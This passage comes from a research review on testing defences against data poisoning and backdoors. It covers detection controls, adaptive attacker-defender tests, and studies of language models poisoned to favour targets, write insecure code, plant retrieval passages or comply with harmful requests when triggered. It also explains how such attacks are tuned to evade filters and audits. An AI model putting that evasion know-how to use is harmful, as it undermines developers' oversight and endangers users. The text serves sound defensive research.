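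Li and colleagues' results for two other filters show why a positive control matters. CLIPScore removes pictures that match their text poorly according to CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. Detect-CLIP looks for backdoor examples in the training data of such models. On BadCLIP++, CLIPScore found 26.3% of the poison and Detect-CLIP found 6.3%, both with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The researchers also planted another attack, Patch Backdoor, in data from the same source, and it can serve as the positive control. CLIPScore found 97.4% of it, so the filter works on this kind of data and BadCLIP++ is harder for it to detect. Detect-CLIP found only 4.8%, no more than it would have caught by flagging examples at random, so its failure on BadCLIP++ is not evidence that the attack is stealthy.

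When researchers filter a dataset, train a model on the rest and find that the attack has weakened, they need another control. The attack may be weaker only because the dataset is smaller or because training runs differ by chance. In a random-removal control, they delete the same number of examples at random and train again. The table gives attack success rates from such a comparison, averaged over three training runs.

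| Examples removed | Text-Guided Backdoor | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 67.2% | 88.7% |
| Random examples, as many as TraceGuard removed | 28.4% | 57.5% | 88.8% |
| TraceGuard's selection | 1.6% | 0.06% | 4.2% |
| All the poison and nothing else | 1.3% | 0.06% | 5.6% |

Random removal lowered BadCLIP's success rate by almost ten percentage points, and without this control, researchers might have credited that drop to the detector. Removing the examples TraceGuard selected worked far better, and about as well as removing exactly the poisoned examples. For Text-Guided Backdoor, the success rate after random removal had a standard deviation of 22 points across the three runs, so the researchers could have learned very little from a single run.

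### Why the number left behind matters

The detection rate measures how much poison a filter removes, but the model learns from what remains. The attack by Souly and colleagues succeeded with 250 planted documents at every model size they tested, but failed with 100. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the success rate.

In the example with a million documents, a detector that finds 90% of the 250 poisoned ones leaves 25, and the attack failed even with 100. If the attacker had planted 2,500, the same detector would leave 250, enough for the attack to succeed. To leave no more than 100, it would have to find 60% of the poisoned documents if there were 250 and 96% if there were 2,500.

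These numbers are not a general safety limit. Souly and colleagues tested no counts between 100 and 250, and their backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, which may be easier to learn than more complicated behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of different sizes on equally large datasets with the same share of poison. The resulting backdoor in language-model agents succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of test prompts for the smallest model and 93% for the largest. An amount of leftover poison that is harmless to one model may therefore compromise another.

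### The retraining test

Researchers can test whether the remaining poison is enough for the attack to work by training a new model on the filtered data. They should compare that model with one trained on the unfiltered data and, ideally, with one trained after removing all the poison. If retraining a large language model costs too much, they can use a smaller one, but Hu and colleagues' results suggest that this could underestimate the poison's effect on the large model.

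The test can show that a detector with a high detection rate fails to stop the attack. TraceGuard found 91.3% of the poison from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack's success rate was 94.0% after filtering, compared with 93.1% before. In a follow-up experiment by Li and colleagues, removing all the poison lowered the success rate to 1.6%. Removing only the examples that TraceGuard had found left the rate at 79.0%, so the 9% that TraceGuard missed was enough to sustain the attack.

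Altering poisoned examples to evade a detector can also weaken the attack, so a low detection rate alone can be mistaken for a successful evasion. In one experiment, Li and colleagues altered the BadCLIP++ examples to evade TraceGuard, and the detection rate fell from 100% to 1%. But even without a filter, the altered attack succeeded in only 8% of cases, down from 87%.

Researchers should also check how well the retrained model does its normal work, and use the controls to help explain any loss. After TraceGuard filtered a dataset poisoned by an attack called Shadowcast, the model's accuracy on clean data fell from 90.2% to 72.0%. Most of this loss came from removing the poisoned examples, not from deleting useful clean ones, because accuracy fell even further, to 69.5%, when the researchers removed all the poison and kept every clean example. The poisoned examples had apparently helped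 the model with that task.

One retrained model per condition is not enough to score a detector reliably. Without any filter, the ToxicTextCLIP attack succeeded in 93.1% of cases in the main comparison and 81.2% in the follow-up, which used one training run per condition. After filtering with TraceGuard, the TokenSwap attack succeeded in 39.2% of cases in the main comparison and 6.3% in the follow-up. Whether a reader concludes that TraceGuard stops TokenSwap could depend on which of these two results they see.

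### Easy and hard targets

Some poisoning attacks have no trigger and are designed to change a model's prediction for one picture, called the target. Papers on these attacks usually choose targets at random and report the average success rate. *MetaPoison* (2020) found that success varied widely among 20 pictures of aeroplanes.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured these differences on a larger scale. They took 100 aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10 and tried to make models assign each one to each of the nine other classes by poisoning 1% of the training images. They ran each of the 900 attacks eight times. The average success rate was 78.9%, but few attacks were close to average. All eight runs succeeded for 58.7% of the attacks, while 17.4% of the attacks succeeded in less than 40% of their runs.

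To predict which targets are hard, they trained 100 models on clean data and recorded each model's prediction for the picture after each of 40 passes through the training data. The share of correct predictions,

EPA = (number of correct predictions) / (100 × 40),

is the picture's ergodic prediction accuracy. Pictures that clean models nearly always classify correctly were harder to poison. For the 50 aeroplanes with the highest EPA, the attack succeeded in 47.3% of cases, compared with 93.8% for the 50 with the lowest.

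Some of that gap may not come from the poison. If clean models already mistake an aeroplane for a bird, an attack that aims for "bird" will seem to succeed even if the poison has no effect. Xu, Zhang and colleagues excluded 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of picture and class for this reason when they compared classes. An average that includes such cases overstates the attack's success. The same problem affects the text attacks in which an unpoisoned model also misclassifies the rewritten sentences.

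EPA isn't reliable on every dataset. On TinyImageNet, which has only 500 training pictures per class, the pattern reversed for one pair of classes, with the attack succeeding 65.6% of the time on high-EPA targets and 25.0% on low-EPA ones. The researchers think the models had not learned these classes well enough for their predictions to be informative.

The difference between targets matters for testing detectors because it grows as the amount of poison shrinks. With 1% of the data poisoned, attacks on pictures of dogs succeeded in 96.3% of cases for high-EPA targets and 98.8% for low-EPA ones. With 0.1% poisoned, the rates were 26.3% and 66.2%. A filter that removed 90% of the poison would take a dataset from 1% poisoned to roughly 0.1%. Judging by these figures, it would protect most high-EPA targets but leave most low-EPA ones exposed.

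Xu, Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting success on the hardest targets, because an attack that works only on easy ones is less powerful than its average success rate suggests. That makes sense for a paper about an attack's strength, but a retraining test of a detector should include the easiest targets, because an attacker who can choose would pick those. If the test used only hard targets, the detector could get credit for stopping attacks that would have failed anyway.

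## Tests in which attacker and defender know of each other

An attacker who knows which detector the developer runs can choose an attack suited to evading it. Detector designers who know the attacks can likewise design for them. When a test pairs a finished attack with a finished detector, the result therefore depends heavily on which came later.

### Why it helps to move second

Suppose an attacker can poison a fine-tuning set either by adding a different string of random characters to each poisoned example or by using the Guatemala poems. A perplexity filter catches only the strings. A word-frequency filter catches the poems but misses the strings, because no string occurs twice. Assume either attack succeeds 80% of the time if the filter misses it and never if the filter catches it. If the defender commits to one filter first, the attacker picks the attack that filter misses and succeeds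 80% of the time. If the attacker commits first, the defender picks the matching filter and the attack always fails.

In general, let u(a, d) be the success rate that attack a still has after detector d has filtered the data. Then

max_a min_d u(a, d) ≤ min_d max_a u(a, d).

On the left side, the defender responds to a known attack, and on the right, the attacker responds to a known detector. In this example, the two sides are 0% and 80%. A paper that tests a new detector on old attacks resembles the left side, and a paper that tests a new attack on old detectors resembles the right. Both papers can report their results accurately and still give readers opposite impressions of how detectable poisoning is.

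The defender could run both filters, but would then get false alarms from both, and the attacker could look for a third attack. An adaptive test accounts for some of this back-and-forth by giving at least one side knowledge of the other. When the defender is given this knowledge, it learns the attack's general method, but not which examples are poisoned.

| | Defender does not know the attack | Defender knows the attack |
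|---|---|---|
| Attacker does not know the detector | Shows whether the attack happens to leave the trace that this detector measures | Shows whether existing attacks leave a usable trace, but not whether later ones will |
| Attacker knows the detector | Shows whether an attacker can evade this detector and what that costs, but not whether another detector would find the attack | Shows how much of the attack's effect survives after each side has replied to the other |

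A result is most informative when the side that knows less about the other wins. Detecting an attack designed to evade the detector is good evidence that the detector works, and getting past a detector designed to catch the attack is good evidence that the attack is stealthy.

### Attacks designed around data filters

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) gave the attacker the advantage in a study of attacks that raise a classifier's overall error instead of planting a backdoor. Their attacker sees the clean training data and the test data, knows how the defender trains the model, and adds poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data. For IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews that the model classifies as positive or negative, that is 750 examples.

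The defender runs one of five filters, removes the 5% of each class with the most unusual scores and trains a linear classifier on the rest. The filters score each example by:

- its distance from the centre of its class,
- the same distance, but only along the line that joins the two class centres,
- the error of a model trained on all the data, including the poison,
- the part of the example that the data's main directions of variation leave unexplained,
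- its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour.

The filters defeated every existing attack that Koh and colleagues tried. The researchers then designed three new attacks, which coordinate the poisoned examples so that each looks ordinary to the filters. The new attacks raised the error on film reviews from 12% to 29%, and the error on Enron, a set of emails that the model sorts into spam and legitimate messages, from 3% to 24%. The researchers ran each filter separately and judged each attack by its result against the filter that limited it most.

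The researchers also tested attacks designed to evade only some of the filters. A simpler version of one attack accounted for the two filters that measure distance from the class centres, but the error-based filter and the filter that uses the main directions of variation kept the error on Enron to 11% or less. An attack adapted from earlier work reached only 10.0% against the error-based filter, then 23.7% after the researchers revised it to account for that filter. They would have overestimated both attacks if they had tested the early versions only against the filters those versions were designed to evade.

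These results are for linear classifiers and a defender who cannot respond to the attack. Koh and colleagues conclude that a better filter would have to account for poisoned points that work together, but they did not build one. Their attacks also did less damage on two image datasets where earlier work had established some guarantees for the two filters that use class centres. The study shows that an informed attacker can evade five common filters at once on some datasets, but it does not show that filtering can never work.

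### How much the attacker has to know

Koh and colleagues give the attacker so much information because they think a defence should hold up even against someone who has it. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, have a different concern: a test that overestimates the attacker gives an inaccurate picture of the threat. They describe an attacker by four things:

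- **Features:** which properties of the data the attacker knows the model uses.
- **Algorithm:** how much the attacker knows about the way the defender trains the model.
- **Instances:** which training examples the attacker has seen.
- **Leverage:** which properties the attacker can change.

A company that trains a malware detector might use a well-known algorithm but keep some features secret, such as a program's reputation score. Its own engineers label the programs, so an attacker who submits one can't choose its label.

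StingRay, an attack by Suciu and colleagues, uses correctly labelled examples that resemble ordinary ones to make a model misclassify one chosen item. It worked in four applications with three kinds of learning algorithm. It got past two existing defences and a third that the researchers had adapted to counter attacks on a single item. The test against the third defence is the most informative because the adaptation gave the defender some knowledge of the attack.

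They also wanted to limit side effects, which they measure with the performance drop ratio:

PDR = performance of the poisoned model / performance of the clean model.

If accuracy falls from 98% to 97%, the ratio of the new accuracy to the old is 0.99. A ratio close to 1, like an unchanged benchmark score, is not evidence of whether detectors would catch the attack.

An attack can be considerably weaker when the attacker has only partial knowledge. When Koh and colleagues withheld the test data from the attacker, who had to use the training data instead, their three attacks raised the error on Enron to 10.9%, 16.5% and 19.0%, compared with 18.3%, 22.6% and 23.7% when the attacker had the test data. The error-based filter also hindered all three attacks when the defender used a different training algorithm or loss function from the one the attacker expected. An attacker who knows the filter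 may therefore still fail because of how the defender trains the model.

Sometimes the attacker knows only what kind of detector to expect. Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend are image attacks by Qi and colleagues (2023), a different group from the Qi and colleagues who used sentence structure as a trigger. Xu and colleagues describe Adap-Patch as a response to detectors that look for unusual features. It left the smallest feature footprint of the attacks that Tajalli and colleagues measured.

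Later researchers had some success against both attacks by repairing the model, which doesn't require finding the poisoned images. *Pick your Poison* tests a repair method against six attacks, including these two. Using trusted images equal to 1% of the training set, the method removed the backdoor from every CIFAR-10 model tested and lowered accuracy by at most 2%. Like other repair results, this is weak evidence about whether anyone could have detected the poison.

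### A detector designed for existing attacks

Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) first gave the advantage to the defender in *Through the Stealth Lens*. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question using passages from a search engine or a document collection. The attacker plants a passage in the collection instead of in the training data, so this is not data poisoning in the usual sense, but the attacker still has to hide a few bad texts among many good ones.

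In the main tests, the model received ten passages per question, one of them planted to produce a particular wrong answer. Several of the attacks use natural-sounding passages. Against one of these attacks, removing the passage with the highest perplexity left the success rate at 31.6%, compared with 30.0% without any defence.

Their own detector uses attention weights, numbers inside the model that indicate how strongly each word of the answer draws on each word of the input. Let A(z) be the total attention that the answer pays to passage z. The detector calculates each passage's share:

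s(z) = 100 × A(z) / (sum of A over all ten passages).

In some versions, A(z) includes only the five or ten words with the most attention, so that passages don't score higher just for being long. If all the passages support the same answer, each share should be close to 10. A planted passage has to outweigh nine others, so its share tends to be higher. The filter removes the passage with the highest share if the variance of the ten shares exceeds 26.2, a threshold the researchers set using clean passages.

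If one passage has a share of 30 and the other nine have about 7.8 each, the variance is about 44, and the filter removes the first passage. If that passage has a share of only 20 and the others have about 8.9 each, the variance is about 11, and the filter keeps all ten.

Choudhary and colleagues tested the detector in two ways, using attacks that had succeeded against an unprotected system. In the first test, the detector was given a clean and a poisoned set of passages for the same question and told them apart correctly 78% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy ranged from 41% to 99%, depending on the model, the questions, the attack and the version of the score. In the second test, it removed the planted passage from a set of ten in 86% of cases, compared with 10% for removing a passage at random.

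It also removed a passage from 24% of the clean sets. This would make it nearly useless as an alarm, because if one question in 1,000 were under attack, it would raise nearly 280 false alarms for every attack it caught. It is more practical as a filter, because the other nine passages usually contain the answer. The researchers report that accuracy on clean questions fell by 4% to 6% on average.

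The existing attacks did not take this detector into account, so Choudhary and colleagues used automated search methods to rewrite planted passages so that they drew less attention but still produced the wrong answer. Across 12 combinations of search method, model and dataset, the attacks succeeded in 22% of cases on average and 35% at most. Some attacks took more than five hours per question on a graphics processor, and the attacker needed the exact question, the nine clean passages and access to the model's internals.

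Choudhary and colleagues describe these attacks as "an extreme limit rather than a practical threat", but their evidence doesn't establish such a limit. They tried only 20 questions per dataset, so the highest success rate, 35%, represents 7 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 59%. Each search ran for only 100 steps. An older attack called CorruptRAG, which nobody had adapted to the filter, succeeded in 38.8% of cases in one setting with the same version of the filter. The questions differed, but this result alone is a reason not to treat 35% as a ceiling.

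The long running times are also weak evidence that evasion has to take a lot of computation. In experiments by Koh and colleagues, one adaptive attack took 286 minutes to raise the error on Enron to 17%, and another took 27 seconds. Someone who had tried only the first method might have concluded that such attacks were impractical.

The filter has limits that don't depend on the attacker's skill. It works only if most of the passages are clean and at least two of them contain the right answer. If only one genuine passage answers the question, that passage may draw the most attention, and the filter could remove it. The researchers also haven't tested it on attacks with other aims, such as changing the style of the answers.

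### Trading effect for stealth

Researchers can learn more by varying how hard the attacker tries to hide than by testing one version of an attack against one detector. Plotting each version's effect against its detectability gives the attack's trade-off curve.

A weaker attack can be more dangerous than a stronger one if it is harder to detect. Suppose a developer discards the dataset whenever a detector raises an alarm. An attack that works 90% of the time when undetected, but has an 80% chance of detection, succeeds in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of attempts. A weaker version that works 40% of the time when undetected, with a 10% chance of detection, succeeds in 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%.

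Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, applied this idea to models that predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan. Their attacker chooses the poisoned examples to maximize

α × damage − (1 − α) × risk of detection,

after scaling the two terms to a similar size. At α = 1, the attacker cares only about damage, and at α = 0.1, mostly about staying hidden. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, so the risk is the attacker's own estimate and not the detection rate of a real detector.

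The researchers first tested three defences. TRIM repeatedly fits the model to the examples with the smallest errors and ignores the rest. Huber regression keeps every example but gives large errors less weight. SEVER removes examples that pull the model's parameters in an unusual way. To score a defence, they compared the model's error on new data with and without it:

gain = 100 × (error without defence − error with defence) / error without defence.

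If a defence raises the error from 0.20 to 0.25, its gain is −25%, and the developer would have been better off without it.

Without a defence, stealthier attacks did less damage, as expected. But most defences had a negative gain against the stealthiest attacks (α = 0.1). This doesn't necessarily make those attacks the most harmful, because when poison does little damage, a defence has little to repair and can easily do more harm than good by removing useful examples. Readers need both the gain and the error without a defence to judge how dangerous an attack is.

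TRIM can also fail when much of the data is poisoned. It assumes that poisoned examples have larger errors than clean ones, but a model trained on heavily poisoned data may fit the poisoned examples better than the clean ones. In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss poisoned examples when they made up about 24% of the data, even though the researchers had given it the exact number.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues designed a defence, BayesClean, to address these failures. It estimates how uncertain the model's predictions are and rejects examples that lie too far outside the expected range. Poison that conflicts with the clean data tends to widen this range, so the defence adjusts to it without an estimate of the poisoning rate. BayesClean outperformed most of the other defences when more than about 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned, including against stealthy attacks.

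In this comparison, however, BayesClean had an advantage because the researchers designed it after studying the attack and did not redesign the attack in response. The poisoning rates are also far above the 3% in the study by Koh and colleagues. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think such rates are realistic when training data comes from sensors, because many devices from one supplier can share the same weakness, but this reasoning does not apply to text from the public web.

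*Pick your Poison* studies another trade-off, between avoiding detection and surviving repair. With more poisoned images, a backdoor is harder to remove but easier to detect, and with fewer, the reverse is true. The paper defines both properties as games:

- **Detectability:** The researchers train one model on clean data and another on poisoned data, then flip a coin to decide which one the detector examines. The detector has some trusted images but not the training data. Its score is the AUROC over many models.
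- **Robustness:** The defender may filter the data, train a model and repair it with trusted images. The defender's score is the model's accuracy on clean images minus the attack success rate.

If a repaired model is 93% accurate and the attack still succeeds in 5% of cases, the defender scores 88 percentage points. Resetting the model's weights would also remove the backdoor, but the defender would score close to zero because the model would be useless.

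The paper's detector is a version of Neural Cleanse designed to rule out patches that work without a backdoor, such as the aeroplane. It first repairs a copy of the suspect model and then looks for a patch that fools the original but not the copy. The aeroplane patch should fool both. According to the paper, attacks on large models and datasets are easier to detect but harder to repair. A developer who tests only small models could therefore underestimate how well detection works on larger ones and overestimate how well repair does.

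### Whether the trade-off is fundamental

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the trade-off between effect and stealth is "fundamental". If one passage in ten changes the answer, it must have had more influence than the other nine, and a detector can look for unusual influence. *Pick your Poison* also calls its trade-off fundamental, because attacks became easier to detect as the number of poisoned images increased.

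The experiments show only that several existing attacks lose some of their effect when they are made harder for particular detectors to find. Varying the number of poisoned images shows the trade-off between effect and detectability for one attack, but a better-designed attack could have a better trade-off. Koh and colleagues, for example, revised two early attacks, and the new versions did more damage after filtering with no more poison. They also prove that, for common two-class linear models and filters of a certain form, an attacker can evade one detector by coordinating the poison, without reducing the poison's effect.

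The trade-off also depends on what the attacker controls. *Pick your Poison* tests an attack that changes the model's parameters directly, and reports that at low detectability it was harder to repair than attacks through the data alone. This result is compatible with a claim about data poisoning only, but it rules out the same claim about all backdoors.

The argument from influence has two gaps. First, influence is not always suspicious. The only good source on an obscure question should have more influence than nine irrelevant passages, which is why Choudhary and colleagues assume that the clean passages agree. Second, a detector has to measure influence, and the researchers acknowledge that attention is only a rough proxy for it. Their adaptive attacks sometimes changed the answer without drawing enough attention to trigger the filter.

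Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether an attack's influence could exist in principle but take too much computation to find. Such an attack would refute the claim for real detectors, even if a detector with unlimited computing power could find the poison. Proving that an attack has this property would require the kind of theoretical argument that Goldwasser and colleagues made for dishonest trainers.

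An experiment could provide weaker evidence against the claim. It would require an attack that keeps its full effect with the same small share of poison while a range of detectors does no better than chance. Defenders would then need the chance to study the attack and design new detectors for it. The claim's supporters would also have to specify in advance which detectors, how much poison and what kind of access the claim covers. Otherwise they could answer every undetected attack by saying that some other detector would have found it.

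## Tests of filters and audits for language models

Most standard detectors were designed for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. A language model writes free-form answers, so its training data and behaviour are both harder to check. Four recent studies tested data filters or audits on language models, with very different assumptions about what the defender knows.

### What changes with text

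An image attack can keep every pixel within a few brightness levels of the original, and readers can compare that limit across papers. Text has no similar scale, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence or the behavior of a program.

Text triggers are also harder to reconstruct. Neural Cleanse changes a patch in small steps until it finds one that works, but a defender can't change a word in small steps and has to try whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token phrases.

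Some poisoned data, like the Guatemala poems, contains no trigger string for a filter to find. A filter can instead use a language model to judge the text by its meaning, but the judgments depend on the model and its instructions, so a result for one such filter may not hold for another.

### Filters that know the attack

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested defences against an attack that makes a model favour a chosen target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They fine-tuned four models on instructions with short answers, then asked each model roughly 50 questions such as "Name your favourite country." They measured the attack success rate as the share of answers that named the target. None of the data filters reliably stopped the attack, even when the defender knew how it worked.

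They ran two kinds of filter, each with and without knowledge of the attack:

- **Word frequency.** The uninformed version compares word counts with those in an ordinary instruction dataset. Its threshold allows at most 5% false alarms on another clean dataset. The informed version compares them with a clean version of the same dataset, so that the poison is the only difference.
- **Language model as judge.** In the uninformed version, GPT-5.1-mini receives up to 1,000 examples, describes anything suspicious and then checks every example against that description. The informed version starts from a full description of the attack and its target.

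The researchers used known attacks as positive controls. Both uninformed filters found every poisoned example of a backdoor that uses the made-up word "BadMagick". The word-frequency filter had a false-alarm rate of 0%, and the judge had a rate of 6.0%. The informed judge found every poisoned example in four other datasets, including two that hide a code in answers to multiple-choice questions. The informed word-frequency filter found all the poisoned examples in one of these four datasets and none in another. The researchers did not run it on the two with hidden codes.

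The table shows the results for the new attack. The success rates are averages over four models and four targets.

| Treatment of the data | Detection rate | False-alarm rate on clean data | Attack success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 51% |
| Random removal of 10% | – | – | 56% |
| Word frequency, uninformed | 4.1% to 5.1% | 3.6% | 52% |
| Word frequency, informed | 4.3% to 5.4% | Not reported | 53% |
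| Judge, uninformed | 0.1% to 1.2% | 7.8% | 53% |
| Judge, informed | 1.4% to 5.8% | Not reported | 48% |
| Rewording every answer (repair) | – | – | 36% |

After training on clean data, the models named the target in only 0.25% of answers.

The uninformed word-frequency filter flagged poisoned examples only slightly more often than clean ones. If half of a dataset were poisoned, at most 59% of the examples it flagged would be poisoned, compared with 50% for random selection. It flagged many examples because of irrelevant features such as code formatting.

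The uninformed judge flagged poisoned data less often than clean data. A defender could not necessarily detect poisoning by reversing the judge's verdicts, because the judge writes a new description of what to look for in each dataset, and its false-alarm rate probably varies with that description.

The missing false-alarm rate matters more for the informed judge. The judge flagged 5.8% of the examples in the dataset that favours the United Kingdom, including one that answered a request for two liquids with "Tea. Rain." Clean answers mention tea too, so a flag like this could be a false alarm. The researchers could have measured the false-alarm rate by running the judge on their clean version of the dataset.

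The small differences in attack success are not informative either, because the researchers did only one training run for each combination of model, target and treatment. In one case, attack success was 2% with the full dataset and 35% after they removed a random tenth of it. Deleting poison at random should not strengthen an attack that much, so most of that difference is probably chance.

### What the filter test leaves open

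Draganov and colleagues used GPT-5.1-mini to screen their poisoned datasets during construction, then used the same model as the judge in the filter test. Its low detection rate is therefore partly a result of how they built the test. This design reasonably models an attacker who knows which judge the defender will use, but it doesn't show how well a different judge would detect the poisoning. The positive controls had not gone through the same screening, so they show that the judge can detect other attacks, but not that this one is inherently harder to detect.

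Most of the datasets were also entirely poisoned, which affects the study's four outlier detectors most because they need a clean majority for comparison. These detectors were activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest, which looks for examples that are easy to separate from the rest. The appendix on implementing the defences gives no settings for them and does not mention adding clean examples. The paper reports no detection rates or positive controls for these four detectors, only that the attack still succeeded in 30% to 82% of cases after filtering.

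Draganov and colleagues also used different features from those in the original methods. They took the features from a general-purpose text model that had never seen the poison, rather than from a model trained on the suspect data. The results are therefore very weak evidence about how these detectors would perform in their usual form.

Retraining on a wholly poisoned dataset is a harsh test for any filter. If a filter removes 40,000 of 50,000 poisoned examples, the remaining 10,000 are still all poisoned. In a separate experiment, the researchers found that the attack depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number, so even a filter that detects 80% of them might hardly weaken it. The detection rates in the table don't have this problem, so they are stronger evidence that the filters failed.

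One result suggests that the poison leaves a trace that a filter can use. The researchers trained a classifier on labelled examples of clean data and all four poisons. It was about 40% accurate, compared with 20% for guessing. They then used it to filter the data before training GPT-4.1 Mini. Attack success fell from 65% to 0% for the dataset that favours Stalin, but remained between 34% and 56% for the other three targets. A real defender would not have labelled examples of the poison, and the researchers ran only one training run per target. Still, the result conflicts with the statement in the paper's summary that "you cannot filter it out".

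The examples looked harmless to the researchers, who acknowledge that they did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice patterns that the filters missed.

### Insecure code without a trigger

Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, studied poisoned training examples that are themselves harmful. Each training example pairs a description of a programming task with code that performs it. In the poisoned examples, the code still works but contains a security flaw, and the description is unchanged. Improta trained three models, CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5, on 1,200 examples, with 0% to 20% of them poisoned.

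The study compares spectral signatures, activation clustering and static analysis, in which a program searches code for known unsafe patterns without running it. The static analyser was Semgrep, a widely used security tool. The table gives rates calculated from the reported results. The rates for spectral signatures are for CodeT5+, the model on which they worked best.

| Poisoned examples among 1,200 | Semgrep: detection rate | Semgrep: false-alarm rate | Spectral signatures: detection rate | Spectral signatures: false-alarm rate |
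|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 8% | – | 10% |
| 60 | 58% | 7% | 28% | 9% |
| 120 | 61% | 6% | 21% | 9% |
| 180 | 61% | 5% | 25% | 6% |
| 240 | 62% | 4% | 25% | 6% |

Improta mainly reports the F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

Semgrep found about 60% of the poisoned examples in every test, but its F1 rose from 0.40 with 60 poisoned examples to 0.70 with 240. The paper describes this rise as better detection, though it happened mainly because precision rises with the poisoning rate. The false-alarm rate also fell, probably because the poisoned examples replaced safe solutions to security-related tasks, some of which Semgrep had flagged by mistake.

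Spectral signatures flagged about 120 examples in most of the tests, whatever the poisoning rate, so they could find at most half of the poisoned examples when there were 240. On CodeT5+, they found 21% to 28% of the poisoned examples, which is weak but better than the 10% expected from flagging 10% of all examples at random. They found 6% to 12% on AST-T5, and only 2% on CodeBERT at the highest poisoning rate. CodeBERT also wrote much worse code than the other two models, and Improta suspects that its features were too poor to separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones. *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?* (2025) cites earlier findings that spectral signatures may not work optimally on code models.

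Activation clustering was erratic. Improta tried four versions, which flagged between about 1% and 61% of the examples in clean data. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the best F1 was 0.40, hardly better than the 0.33 from flagging every example. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 2p / (1 + p) when a share p of the data is poisoned.

Improta concludes that poison without a trigger leaves no distinct pattern in the models' features. The study can't establish this, because it has no positive control with a trigger to show that the two feature-based detectors work on these models and this small dataset. It also doesn't report how often the poisoned models wrote insecure code. If the attack failed on some of them, a feature-based detector may have had little to find. This problem doesn't affect the Semgrep results, because Semgrep examines the code directly.

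A defender can also check the finished model's output for insecure code. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) proposes CodeScan, a scanner that compares the structure of many generated programs and looks for recurring flaws. It compares structure because scanners that look for repeated tokens are ineffective on code.

### A filter score at a low poisoning rate

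Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, study an attacker who contributes examples that make a fine-tuned model more likely to reveal other contributors' questions. The best filter they tried, an anomaly detector called CVDD, reached an F1 of 0.378 and missed most of the poison.

An F1 score alone does not determine the detection rate. CVDD's score of 0.378 is possible with any detection rate of at least 23%, and since CVDD missed most of the poison, its rate was between 23% and 50%. If a filter flags exactly as many examples as are poisoned, its precision, detection rate and F1 are all equal. At the study's default of 100 poisoned and 5,040 clean examples, a filter with this score would then catch 38 poisoned examples and wrongly flag 62 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. A real defender could not choose that cutoff without knowing the poisoning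 rate.

Furukawa and Oprea call filtering "largely ineffective", which is fair if the aim is to remove the attack. But a filter with an F1 of 0.378 would still be detecting a real difference between poisoned and clean examples, since flagging every example at this poisoning rate would give an F1 of only 0.04. Such a filter could help a developer decide which contributions to check by hand.

### Questioning the finished model

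Draganov and colleagues also audited their models after training. One audit used Petri, a tool in which one language model questions the suspect model over several turns and another grades the conversation. The four models that favoured Reagan scored between 6.2 and 7.8 on a 0-to-10 scale of how much they needed attention, and an unpoisoned model scored 6.4. When Petri was instructed to look for favouritism, the poisoned models scored between 4.0 and 6.4, and the unpoisoned one scored 4.5. An auditor could not have told from these scores which models were poisoned.

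Direct questions worked better. The researchers asked the models about their favourite thing, their loyalties and what they should or shouldn't mention, and used GPT-5 to judge whether something was wrong. GPT-5 flagged a problem in every audit of the four poisoned models and in 30% of the audits of the unpoisoned one. But it identified the problem as favouritism in at most 60% of the audits of any model, and in none of the audits of OLMo-2. Its explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of the audits of one model, 30% for another and none for the remaining two.

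The comparison may exaggerate how well direct questions work. The researchers compared four poisoned models with a single unpoisoned one, described only as Gemma-3. Fine-tuning had made the poisoned models answer very briefly. If the unpoisoned model had not gone through similar training, the short answers could have caused some of the alarms. A better control would be the version of each model that the researchers had already fine-tuned on clean short answers for other tests.

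The same audits did worse on a backdoored version of the attack, in which the models favour Catholicism only when a request refers to Reagan. Direct questions raised an alarm in 80% of the audits of Gemma-3 and in 20%, 10% and 0% of those of the other three poisoned models, compared with 10% for the unpoisoned one. None of the explanations mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. The researchers conclude that the backdoors evade audits, but the Gemma-3 result is an exception.

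Half of the dataset for these backdoors was clean, so it tests filtering more realistically than the wholly poisoned sets. The backdoor also survived filtering by the informed judge in this test, but the paper gives no detection rate for it, and the outlier detectors were not run on this dataset.

### Searching for a trigger from the weights

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test whether a user who downloads a model can find the trigger. The backdoors make the models comply with harmful requests, label dangerous text as safe, or become negative in general or about one person. The user has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but does not have the training data or a trusted model for comparison, and does not know whether there is a backdoor.

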